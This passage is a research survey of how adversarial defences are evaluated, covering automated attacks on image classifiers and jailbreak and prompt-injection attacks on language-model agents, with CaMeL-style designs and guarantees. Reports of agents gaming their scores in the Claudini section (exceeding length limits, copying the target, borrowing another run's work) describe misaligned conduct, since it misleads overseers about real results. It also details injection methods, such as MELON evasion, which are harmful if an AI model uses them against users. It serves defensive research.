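AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, automates the tuning. It runs four attacks on every image and counts the image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, for 100 steps against each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong class, again with nine targets.
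- Square, a random search that needs only the model's scores, with up to 5,000 queries.

With 100 steps and a budget of 8 pixel levels, Auto-PGD adjusts its step size as follows:

1. Start with steps of 16 levels, enough to cross the whole permitted range of a colour value.
2. Check progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.
3. Halve the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss. Also halve it if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size stayed the same at that check.
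4. After each halving, go back to the best point found so far.

If only 15 of the first 22 steps (68%) raise the loss, the step size drops to 8 levels. The large early steps explore the permitted region, and the small later ones refine the best result.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, mostly from recent conference papers. For 48 of them, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, robust accuracy was 0.03 points higher under AutoAttack than in the original evaluation, which had used PGD with 180 restarts.

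The set needs a variety of attacks because one that works well on one network can be much weaker on another. On a k-Winners-Take-All network, FAB did not fool the model on any image, while Square reduced accuracy to 20.44%. On another network, Square reduced accuracy only to 71.43%, while targeted DLR reduced it to 0.53%.

Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. It uses the same losses on every model, so it isn't an adaptive attack. Those losses contain no term for a detector, and AutoAttack's gradient attacks fail if the defence has a non-differentiable step that nobody has replaced with a differentiable approximation.

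For defences that make random choices, Croce and Hein changed AutoAttack's set of attacks by hand. They averaged 20 gradients at each step and dropped FAB, because its adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can make them fail. The modified attack reduced ME-Net's accuracy to 26.3% with adversarial training and 18.2% without. Tramèr and colleagues had got 32% and 15% with an attack built for ME-Net, so a lightly modified standard attack did about as well. On k-Winners-Take-All, though, AutoAttack did far worse than the attack by Tramèr and colleagues.

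### Searching through known parts

Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, automated the choice of attack as well. Their tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, combines parts taken from published adaptive attacks:

- **Attacks.** There are eight, from a single gradient step to gradient-free search, with settings such as the number of steps, restarts and gradient averaging.
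- **Changes to the network.** During the search, the tool can remove a layer or apply BPDA. The smooth substitute is either the identity or one of two small networks trained to imitate the original step.
- **Losses.** These can be targeted or untargeted and can use logits or probabilities. Feature matching is among them.

The tool first tries each change to the network with one standard attack and keeps the best. It then tests 64 combinations of attack, settings and loss on 100 images, using the results so far to propose the next combination. It keeps the best 16, tests them on twice as many images, keeps the best four, and continues this way until one is left. It sets aside the images on which this attack succeeds and repeats the process on the rest, normally until it has a sequence of three attacks. An attack on an image counts as a success only if it works on the original defended model.

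This trial and error can replace some analysis. Against thermometer encoding, which turns colour values into lists of zeros and ones, the attack reduced accuracy to 18.5% with the identity as the substitute and to 3.7% with the larger of the two trained networks. Athalye and colleagues had written their substitute for this encoding by hand, from its definition. For JPEG compression, the identity worked best.

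Yao and colleagues compared their tool with AutoAttack on 24 defended models, adding BPDA to AutoAttack so that its gradient attacks would work on all of them. On ten models, their tool lowered accuracy by 3.0 to 50.8 points more than AutoAttack did. On five leading adversarially trained models, the two results differed by at most 0.08 points, probably because there were few adversarial examples left for either tool to find.

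For three of the defences, there is also an attack designed by people. The table gives the accuracy left by each method.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Automated search | Attack designed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Detector by Yu, Hu and colleagues | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| Detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 39.54% with three attacks, 26.87% with eight | 31.6% |

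Yao and colleagues had removed the method behind the 0.16% from the search to see whether the tool could find another attack that worked. On the detector by Yu, Hu and colleagues, the tool chose a fairly weak attack. The weakness helped because it left the altered images with ordinary confidence, so they got past the detector. Tramèr and colleagues had designed their attack around the detector's two tests, and the search achieved most of what their attack did without any description of those tests.

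The results depend heavily on computing time. On another adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All network, at a perturbation budget of 4/255, the search left 63.56% accuracy with its default limit of three seconds per image for each attack. When Yao and colleagues raised the limit to 30 seconds, accuracy fell to 17.70%, so keeping the default would have overestimated robustness by more than 45 points.

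The tool's reported speed can also be misleading. On one robust model, the attack it found ran in 226 minutes, compared with 818 for AutoAttack, but searching for it had taken another 761 minutes.

*Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates a narrower choice, building new ensembles from AutoAttack's components. Both methods can only use components that someone has put in the library. Yao and colleagues say that they automate part of the process and that fully automated techniques cannot find truly new attacks.

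### Breaking defences from their code

A person attacking a published defence has to get its code running before choosing a loss. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, language models that can run programs and edit files, could do the whole job.

AutoAdvExBench contains 51 implementations of defences against adversarial examples, taken from 46 papers. Automatic filters narrowed 612,495 research papers to 1,652 that might describe such defences. From these, 211 varied defences with public code were selected, but most didn't work after a few hours of effort. The benchmark also includes 24 defences from a Google self-study course, which are real ideas rewritten as short, clear exercises.

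The agent can have the paper, the code, a working version of the defended model and 1,000 images. It must return altered images within the budget, which is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting every defence's accuracy under attack. When a single score is needed, they count a defence as broken if that accuracy is below half its clean accuracy.

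By that rule, even a perfect agent probably couldn't score 100%. The collection includes TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and AutoAttack left a TRADES network with 53.08% accuracy, well over half of its clean accuracy of 84.92%.

General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences, so Carlini and colleagues built an agent that works in four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 research implementations got through each stage with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best-performing model on this set in the March 2025 version of the paper.

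| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model on an image | 31 |
| Make the calculation differentiable | 22 |
| Attack with one gradient step | 13 |
| Attack with many steps | 11 |

The agent failed on 20 defences at the first stage, most often because it couldn't convert complicated image processing into a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Giving the agent the defence's paper didn't help, and giving it a published attack on the defence made little difference.

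Results on the exercises were much better, and the ranking of the models changed:

| Agent | Exercises | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

(The last two rows come from the final version of *AutoAdvExBench*. The March version is inconsistent about Claude 3.5 Sonnet on research code, giving 13%, 6 of 51 and 9 of 51.)

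Since the exercises use real defence ideas, much of the gap must come from the code. The comparison is approximate because the two collections contain different defences and the research code includes more models that are hard to break at all.

These scores probably understate what 2026 agents could do. The project's results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists models only up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the newest model named in the final version's summary is Opus 4. Both models are from 2025.

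### Agents that design attack algorithms

*Claudini* (2026) gave newer agents a different task. They had to write better algorithms for attacking language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The attacks add a short string of tokens x to the model's input and search for the string most likely to produce a chosen output t:

L(x) = sum over i of log p(tᵢ | input with x, earlier tokens of t).

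The paper reports the negative of this quantity, so lower values mean stronger attacks. All the methods use the model's gradients or scores, and the agents never write the string themselves.

Each agent starts with 33 published attack methods, their results, and a script that tests new methods under a fixed compute limit. It reads the earlier results, writes a new method, runs it, and uses the outcome to plan the next one. Most runs used Claude Opus 4.6 and lasted about 100 rounds.

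The main tests used two open models. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, from OpenAI, classifies messages as safe or unsafe. Meta-SecAlign-70B was trained to resist prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in outside material override the user's request.

| | GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Development | One harmful query on the same model | Random outputs on three unrelated models |
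| Computation per development run | 10^15 operations | 10^17 operations |
| Held-out test | 40 harmful queries | 50 harmless instructions |
| Computation per test attack | 3 × 10^17 operations | 10^18 operations |
| Success, best existing method | 48% | 82%, after automatic tuning |
| Success, best agent-designed method | 80% | 100% |

A second, independent run against the safeguard model reached 75%, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. The 80% is the best of many versions tested on the same 40 queries, so it may slightly overstate how well the algorithm performs, though each successful attack is still a failure of the safeguard.

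Optuna, a standard program for adjusting an algorithm's settings, did the automatic tuning. It had 100 trials for each of 25 existing methods, while Claude had about 100 trials in total. Claude's sixth version beat Optuna's best result on the development task, and Claude's best version reached a loss about ten times lower than Optuna's. Optuna's settings also kept improving on the development targets after they had stopped improving on new ones.

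Averaged over five models, Claude's two best methods had a loss of 1.85 on new random targets, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned method. On Llama-2-7B, however, they did worse than a tuned version of a 2023 method. Their losses were 4.17 and 4.49, compared with 3.05.

Most of the gains came from combining published methods and adjusting their settings. In the random-output run, Claude's best method merged two earlier versions and was one of 46 variants of that design that differed only in their settings. The few new ideas were mostly ways to restart a stuck search. When Claude started with one published method instead of 33, its best loss was 2.12 rather than 0.12, even though it could still search the internet.

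The agents also found ways to improve their scores without improving the attack. After about 95 versions in one run, Claude began lengthening the string beyond the limit and starting each search from the previous best answer. The development loss fell sharply, but results on held-out queries did not improve. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found that it could copy the target output into the starting input, and the researchers told it to stop. In another run, they had to intervene when it began borrowing from a Claude run on the same machines. An evaluator who uses such agents therefore needs held-out tests and a person, or at least a separate program, to check that the agents follow the rules.

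### Does the 2020 claim still hold?

The claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated no longer holds for tuning, because programs set step sizes and other details better than many defence designers have done by hand. The claim is also too strong for choosing among known losses and attacks. The search by Yao and colleagues came close to two of the three expert attacks in their comparison and, when allowed eight attacks, beat the third. The original reason for the claim still holds for any fixed set of attacks, as AutoAttack's result on k-Winners-Take-All shows.

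*Claudini* describes its method as an automated form of adaptive attack and proposes it as the minimum that any new defence should withstand. The proposal is reasonable, because a defence that an automated attack breaks has failed, whatever the attack was designed for. But the agents didn't adapt anything to Meta-SecAlign. They had developed their algorithms on other models, and the loss was the same throughout. For the safeguard model, the researchers chose the target output to fit the way that model reports its verdicts, so people had already done the part of the work that depended on understanding the defence.

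*AutoAdvExBench* is a better test of that part. It includes six of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke, and the agents in the March 2025 version broke only two of them, Mixup Inference and k-Winners-Take-All. They failed to break the Max-Mahalanobis defence, which AutoAttack alone reduces to 0% accuracy, so the difficulty there was probably the code rather than the choice of attack.

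Other failures do seem to come from a lack of understanding. In one case, the agent replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that just added up the input pixels. When a gradient existed but wasn't useful for the attack, the agent never identified the right fix. These failures support the 2020 claim for agents from early 2025, but they are weak evidence about later ones.

Automated tools can also be weak in a new setting. *APEX* (2026), a paper on a defence for AI agents, tried an automated attack tool called AutoDojo with one language model and found that it hardly improved on the standard attacks. The paper therefore left that test out of its adaptive results, which was the right decision because a reader could have mistaken the tool's failure for evidence of robustness.

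Newer agents were probably trained on published attacks against many of the defences in *AutoAdvExBench*, so a higher score today could partly reflect memory. Testing whether agents can understand an unfamiliar defence requires defences that appeared after the agents' training data ends and that nobody has publicly broken. Carlini and colleagues expect new defences to keep appearing quickly enough to update the benchmark in this way.

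## What do adaptive attacks show about defences of language models?

Language models are open to two kinds of attack that resemble adversarial examples. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that the model reads for the user, such as an email or a web page. Prompt injection matters most for agents, because a model that can send mail or move money may carry out the hidden instructions. (Some papers call this indirect prompt injection and count jailbreaks as the direct kind.)

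In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time. Defences of image classifiers failed in much the same way, though attack success is harder to define and measure for language models.

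### From pixels to text

An attacker can raise a colour value in an image slightly and see how the loss changes. Text doesn't allow small steps like this, because replacing one token can change the meaning completely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible strings of 20 tokens. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses gradients only to suggest replacement tokens, then tests the suggestions on the model. Nasr and colleagues note that GCG takes 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens (500 steps of 512 queries each). They consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally prefer attacks that rewrite the text directly.

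Attacks on language models also usually have no perturbation budget. An image attack has to stay close to the original image because a large enough change, such as turning a cat into a dog, would change the right answer. A language model should refuse to explain how to build a bomb however someone asks, so there is no original input to stay close to. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers almost always leave the attacker's input unlimited for this reason. Researchers can still limit the attacker's effort, such as the number of queries or the computing time, and a success rate means little unless they report that effort.

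The usual attack loss, as in *Claudini*, is the probability of a reply the attacker has chosen. For a jailbreak, this is often an agreeable opening sentence, on the assumption that a model that starts by agreeing will go on to help. For a prompt injection, it's a specific tool call. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind's account of testing its own models, maximised

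L(x) = (average log-probability of the tokens in the malicious call) − (average log-probability of the tokens in a refusal).

This loss is inconsistent. Suppose the malicious call has 50 tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 1% and each of the others 99.9%. The average log-probability is −0.093. For an eight-token refusal with a probability of 90% per token, the average is −0.105. The loss is slightly positive, which suggests that the attack is ahead, but the model makes the call about 1% of the time and gives that exact refusal 43% of the time. The loss also penalises variations, such as different quotation marks, that would still produce a working call. Shi and colleagues tried several other versions, but none made the search more efficient in practice.

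Success is also harder to check for attacks on language models than for attacks on image classifiers. An evaluator can verify a misclassified image by comparing two labels, but deciding whether a reply to a jailbreak is harmful takes judgement. Researchers usually leave this decision to another language model, called a judge. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to the attacker, and that attackers can fool judges. They also note that a defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge may get a near-perfect score because the two models make the same mistakes.

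An attack's success rate is a lower limit on what the strongest attacker could achieve, but only if the counted successes are real. Similarly, a classifier's accuracy under a given attack is an upper limit on its robust accuracy. Success is easier to verify for prompt injection than for jailbreaking, because a program can check whether the agent carried out the injected instruction, such as sending an email.

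### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* all follow the same loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate inputs.
2. Score them by running the defended model.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the candidates, or the method that produces them, and repeat.

Nasr and colleagues ran this loop with four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attacker was GCG, which they used against only one defence.
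- The reinforcement-learning attacker was a language model without safety training. It received the method section of the defence's paper, sent an input, saw the response and a score, and tried again, for five rounds. It ran 32 such sessions per example, and training then adjusted its weights towards inputs that had scored well.
- The search attacker kept a varied pool of earlier attempts and asked a language model to improve on some of them. A second model scored each result from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no would have turned the process into random search. It had up to 800 queries per scenario.
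- The human attackers were more than 500 participants in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

The defences fall into four types. Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the prompt. Spotlighting marks off part of the text with special tokens, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds an optimised instruction against jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are detectors that filter the model's inputs or outputs. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

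Eight of the twelve ran on AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents do everyday tasks such as managing a calendar. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack with the search attack on 80 scenarios. The model is Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MetaSecAlign, a specially trained version of Llama 3.3 70B. The last column gives the median number of queries before the first success, leaving out scenarios where the search failed.

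| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign | 73% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
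| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

On this model, Spotlighting and PromptGuard do very little even against the fixed attack, which succeeds almost as often with them as without them. Attack success rates on fixed tests of such defences can be very low partly because the underlying model already resists the attacks. GPT-5 Mini, for example, resisted every fixed attack without any added defence, but the search attack succeeded against it in 75% of scenarios.

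PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. As with detectors for images, comparing it fairly with the others would require setting them all to the same false-positive rate.

The reinforcement-learning attacker was used against the other four defences. It succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, compared with 96% for GCG, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. Against StruQ, where the goal was to make the model output a fixed phrase, it succeeded in every case tested.

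Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the input, and rejects the input if the model fails. The attacker had to get past this check and make the main model do a different task, such as spotting spam instead of judging whether a text is positive. The attack got past the check every time, and the main model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as without the defence.

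MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by an instruction to summarise. If the agent makes the same tool calls both times, the request can't have caused them, so MELON flags the material as containing an injection. The search attack succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B when the attacker model had no information about this method. When the attacker model was given a description of it, it soon wrote injections that took effect only when the agent wasn't summarising, and success rose to 95%. Keeping the second instruction secret had offered little protection because some injections behaved differently in the two runs by chance.

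Automated attackers also found ways to score well without succeeding. Against StruQ, the attacker learned to repeat the target phrase many times, which made the model likely to echo it but was not evidence about whether the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all the attacks by hand.

The results are less conclusive for GPT-5 Mini with added defences. The search succeeded in 47% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, compared with 75% without a defence. These defences may have helped, or they may only have made successful attacks harder to find. The attack had one run per scenario, and its results varied a lot between runs. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget to raise the success rates.

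### Eight defences for Gemini

Shi and colleagues studied in detail how an attacker could steal private information, such as a passport number, from a user's conversation with Gemini. The user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar event, and hidden text in it tells the model to send the information to the attacker. The attacker doesn't know the information in advance, so a single injected text has to work across many conversations. The researchers measured success on 500 conversations not used to develop the attack.

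Their three main attacks use the same propose-and-score loop. In Actor-Critic, one model suggests texts and another suggests improvements, guided by the target's probabilities. Beam Search adds random tokens and keeps those that raise the probability of the malicious call. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) uses only the model's replies, and measures progress by how many characters separate a reply from the desired call. Against Gemini 2.0 without defences, at least one attack succeeded on more than 70% of conversations in every setting. A highly successful text cost less than $10 to make.

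They then tested eight defences twice. They first developed the attacks against the undefended model and tried them on the defended one, then searched for attacks directly against the defended model. The table gives the highest success rate among the three attacks, for the calendar and a passport number.

| Defence | Made without the defence | Made against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
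| Spotlighting | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing the retrieved text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| A warning after the retrieved text | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Rejecting improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Asking the model to check itself | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees the retrieved text and the reply | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that sees the user's request and the reply | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive attack did at least as well as the non-adaptive one in 16 of the 24 combinations of attack and defence, and worse in the other eight. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model sometimes gives the search a noisy score, much like gradient masking. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the text from the non-adaptive attack, so an evaluator needs to take the higher of the two success rates for each combination. Running only the adaptive attack would have given a rate of 14.8% against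 the classifier that sees the retrieved text, although the non-adaptive attack reached 68.2%.

Two defences did well in both tests, but Shi and colleagues caution that they probably fit the simple test too closely. The defence that warns the model never to reveal private information would also stop a user from sending a passport number to a travel agent. The attacks needed only one extra tool call, and a longer attack might get past the classifiers.

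Google then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful injections paired with safe replies. On 1,799 prompts with texts made for Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. New attacks on Gemini 2.5 gave a less flattering result:

| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
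| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points, so the training clearly made these attacks harder. But an attacker can choose the best method, and for the calendar TAP still succeeded nearly every time. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool, which may explain part of the difference. Google used the same three attack methods to produce training data and to test the result, so the figures don't show how well the model resists other methods. (All these tests were on the model alone, without the other safeguards that Google adds to its products.)

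### Attempts and turns

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of targets broken within a given number of attempts, and the two can differ greatly. In one scenario of the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, only 0.2% of submissions worked against GPT-5 Mini with Prompt Sandwiching. If submissions were independent, 500 of them would have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failures and can reuse an input that works.

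The competition and the automated search shared 29 scenarios. In each scenario, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each scenario and the search ran only once. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search.

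Success rates per submission are a poor way to compare defences, because they can also make a model look easier to attack with a defence than without one. In one scenario, 9.3% of submissions worked against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defence and 23.8% worked with PromptGuard. PromptGuard is a detector placed in front of the same model, so it is unlikely to have made the model easier to attack. The people who attacked the defended version may have been more skilled, or may have submitted working inputs repeatedly.

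Even simple random edits can make an attack more effective. Shi and colleagues started with an injection that worked on 4% of their validation conversations, then randomly removed vowels and changed the case of letters, keeping the best version so far. After 100 steps, it worked on 32%. The model's computed probability of making the malicious call had little relation to how often the attack succeeded.

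Newer work shows the same gap between fixed and repeated attacks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes PIPETTE, a system for training agents to resist injections. Ready-made attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts against two small models trained with it. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers chose those tasks because simple attacks had worked on them before the training, so the 10% is a stress-test result, not an estimate for typical tasks.

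An attacker can also make several tries within one conversation. In May 2026, Cisco compared the two approaches on 15 commercial models, using about 30,000 single-message attacks and nearly 7,000 attacks over several turns. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, the success rate against Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% with single messages to 73% over several turns. The rate against GPT-5.4 rose from the low single digits to nearly 25%, and the rates against Anthropic's Claude models rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16%. Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest multi-turn rate, 88%, with its reasoning mode off, and turning that mode on cut the rate roughly in half.

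Amazon's three Nova models had lower attack success rates in Cisco's multi-turn test than in its single-turn test, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate of all, about 8%. An attacker who may send several messages can stop after one, so the best multi-turn attack on a given goal can't be worse than the best single-turn attack. Either the two tests used requests of different difficulty, or Cisco's multi-turn attacks missed some ways of breaking the Nova models. The 8% rate is therefore not good evidence that Nova 2 Lite is the most robust model in the group.

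### Are the problems too loosely defined?

Rando and colleagues think that research on attacking and defending language models may go another decade without meaningful progress. In the title of their paper's 2026 version, they write that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress". After ten years, researchers still haven't solved robustness to small changes in images, where the goal, the permitted changes and the measure of success are all clear. For language models, all three are vague, and automated search for attacks is weaker. Companies also change their models without notice, so nobody can reliably repeat an earlier test.

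The vagueness also affects defenders. Adversarial training for images searches for the worst change inside a known budget. Without a budget or a reliable loss, training can only cover attacks that someone has already found. *The Attacker Moves Second* gives this claim some support, since new attacks broke three defences trained this way. Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr helped write both that paper and the critique, so the two aren't independent.

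Rando and colleagues discuss several replies, including that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real ones. Another is that preventing jailbreaks should be simpler than classifying images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it's difficult even to specify which outputs to avoid.

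The strongest evidence against their pessimism is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true for typical attacks but doubt that worst-case security has improved much. The results for Gemini 2.5 fit this description well, since attack success fell a lot for old attacks but only a little for the best new attack on the calendar.

They recommend separating research on real security problems from research aimed at scientific understanding. Security research can be useful without an exact definition of "harm", as long as the danger is clear. Research aimed at scientific understanding should address a narrower problem that people can measure, such as jailbreaks that may add only a fixed number of tokens. That would bring back something like a perturbation budget, although a defence that passed such a test could still fail against a longer message.

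Prompt injection into agents is already close to a well-defined problem, because a program can check which tools the agent called. But the check can be wrong, and human judges in the competition had to settle appeals when AgentDojo's automatic check failed.

### Guarantees by design

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, doesn't try to make the model recognise injections. It limits what an injection can do if the model believes it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works:

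1. A planning model reads the user's request, but none of the untrusted material, and writes a short program of tool calls.
2. An ordinary interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from an email or web page, a second model reads the text and returns a value. This model can't call tools or send instructions to the planner.
3. The interpreter attaches a label to each value, recording for example where it came from.
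4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies written in ordinary code.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a report to the address in Bob's latest email. Hidden text in the email couldn't add a step that deletes files, because the plan already exists. But the text could make the second model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A policy that forbids sending confidential files to an address from an untrusted source would then block the call.

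This guarantee is the nearest counterpart to a certificate, because it covers every text the attacker might insert and doesn't depend on how well anyone has searched for attacks. Nasr and colleagues didn't test CaMeL because the plan didn't depend on untrusted text in most of their scenarios, so injections were guaranteed to fail there. They suggest testing such systems on tasks where the plan does depend on untrusted text.

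CaMeL's policies matter as much as its separate models. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies switched off, and 138 of 141 injections in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks. In two trials without policies, the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planner wrote a loop that would carry out any instructions in the file, which gave the attacker control again.

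CaMeL guarantees that the agent follows the policies, but not that it does what the user wants. For example, an injection can still put a false statement in a summary. In CaMeL's original evaluation, two injections counted as successes. One was a payment that a document had asked for, which CaMeL's designers consider outside its threat model. The other counted because the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's check searched for words in those reviews. CaMeL also treats the user as trusted, so it doesn't protect against jailbreaks.

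The designers acknowledge that some information can leak through side channels, according to *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025). For instance, if a program visits a web page only when a private number is above 1,000, the page's owner can infer from a visit that the number is above 1,000, even though the program never sends it. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that the interpreter uses a restricted form of Python, whose features make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

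The practical costs vary by task:

- *CapLite* (2026), which proposes a cheaper rival for small models, counted 20 successes in 13,935 attacks on CaMeL. CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for an undefended agent.
- *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found that new injections succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL. But CaMeL completed only 27.5% of tasks, while another defence, PromptArmor, let through 7.5% of injections and completed 90% of tasks.
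- *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a simplified version that separates the planner from the reader. It blocked all 210 attacks and gave a useful summary for nine of ten web pages, but the plan for these tasks never depended on what a page said.

The planner also has to write code for tool outputs it hasn't seen. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) had to add a description of every output's format before agents could complete a reasonable share of tasks. It describes this as a small, one-off job for each set of tools. A more fundamental limit is that some tasks require the agent to read something before deciding what to do next, and the planner can't do this because it can't see the material.

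### What Vassilev's theorem proves

Vassilev (2026) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that no list of guardrails can be complete. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt*, the proof shows that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make the AI disregard them. The proof builds on Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorems, which show that a consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from them. Adding one of those statements as an axiom produces a larger system with the same problem. Similarly, adding a guardrail against a new jailbreak leaves room for another.

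The theorem covers only the existence of such a prompt, not how to find one or how long a search would take. A system that fails on half of harmful requests and one that fails on a single prompt in 10^50 both fit the theorem, but defending them would be very different.

Gödel's theorems also don't apply to every finite set of rules, and some simple mathematical theories are complete. No prompt can defeat the guardrail of a system that refuses every request, so the result can only concern systems that answer open-ended requests. It also can't rule out narrow guarantees like CaMeL's, since no prompt can make an agent send an email if it has no tool for sending one.

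NIST, the American standards institute where Vassilev works, concludes that conventional security models can never make AI completely immune to attack. The more modest practical consequence is that developers still have reason to keep looking for jailbreaks after blocking all the known ones. The attacks on the twelve defences had already given them good reason to do so, and also measured how much effort an attacker needed.

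### Making attacks expensive

Vassilev advises defenders to keep searching for new attacks, update the guardrails after each discovery, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Help Net Security quotes him as saying the goal is a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". This is a sensible standard, but a defender has to show what resources an attack requires.

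The published attacks needed little money or few queries. The attacks on Gemini 2.0 cost $10. Against MetaSecAlign, the search succeeded 96% of the time with a median of 37 queries, compared with 100% and 14 queries against the ordinary Llama model. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of graphics processors, because anyone can rent such a cluster. They didn't look for the most efficient attack, so attackers may need fewer queries than they report. However, neither their automated tests nor Google's included an operator who limits queries or blocks suspicious accounts, which could make a real attack slower and riskier.

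How well rapid patching works depends on which attacks are used to retrain the model. Zorz reports an experiment that used two automated tools to attack the same small model, then retrained a copy on each tool's successful attacks. PISmith found 7,132 attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. Under the most effective of three new attacks, the model trained on the larger collection failed on 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other model. The researchers think that the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so the larger collection didn't cover more kinds of attack. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of four set-ups.

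Combining layers of protection can help even when each has weaknesses. Under the TAP attack, Gemini 2.5 alone failed in 94.6% of calendar conversations and Gemini 2.0 with the warning failed in 10.8%, while Gemini 2.5 with the warning failed in 6.2%. Most of the protection came from the warning, which is also the layer most likely to interfere with legitimate requests.

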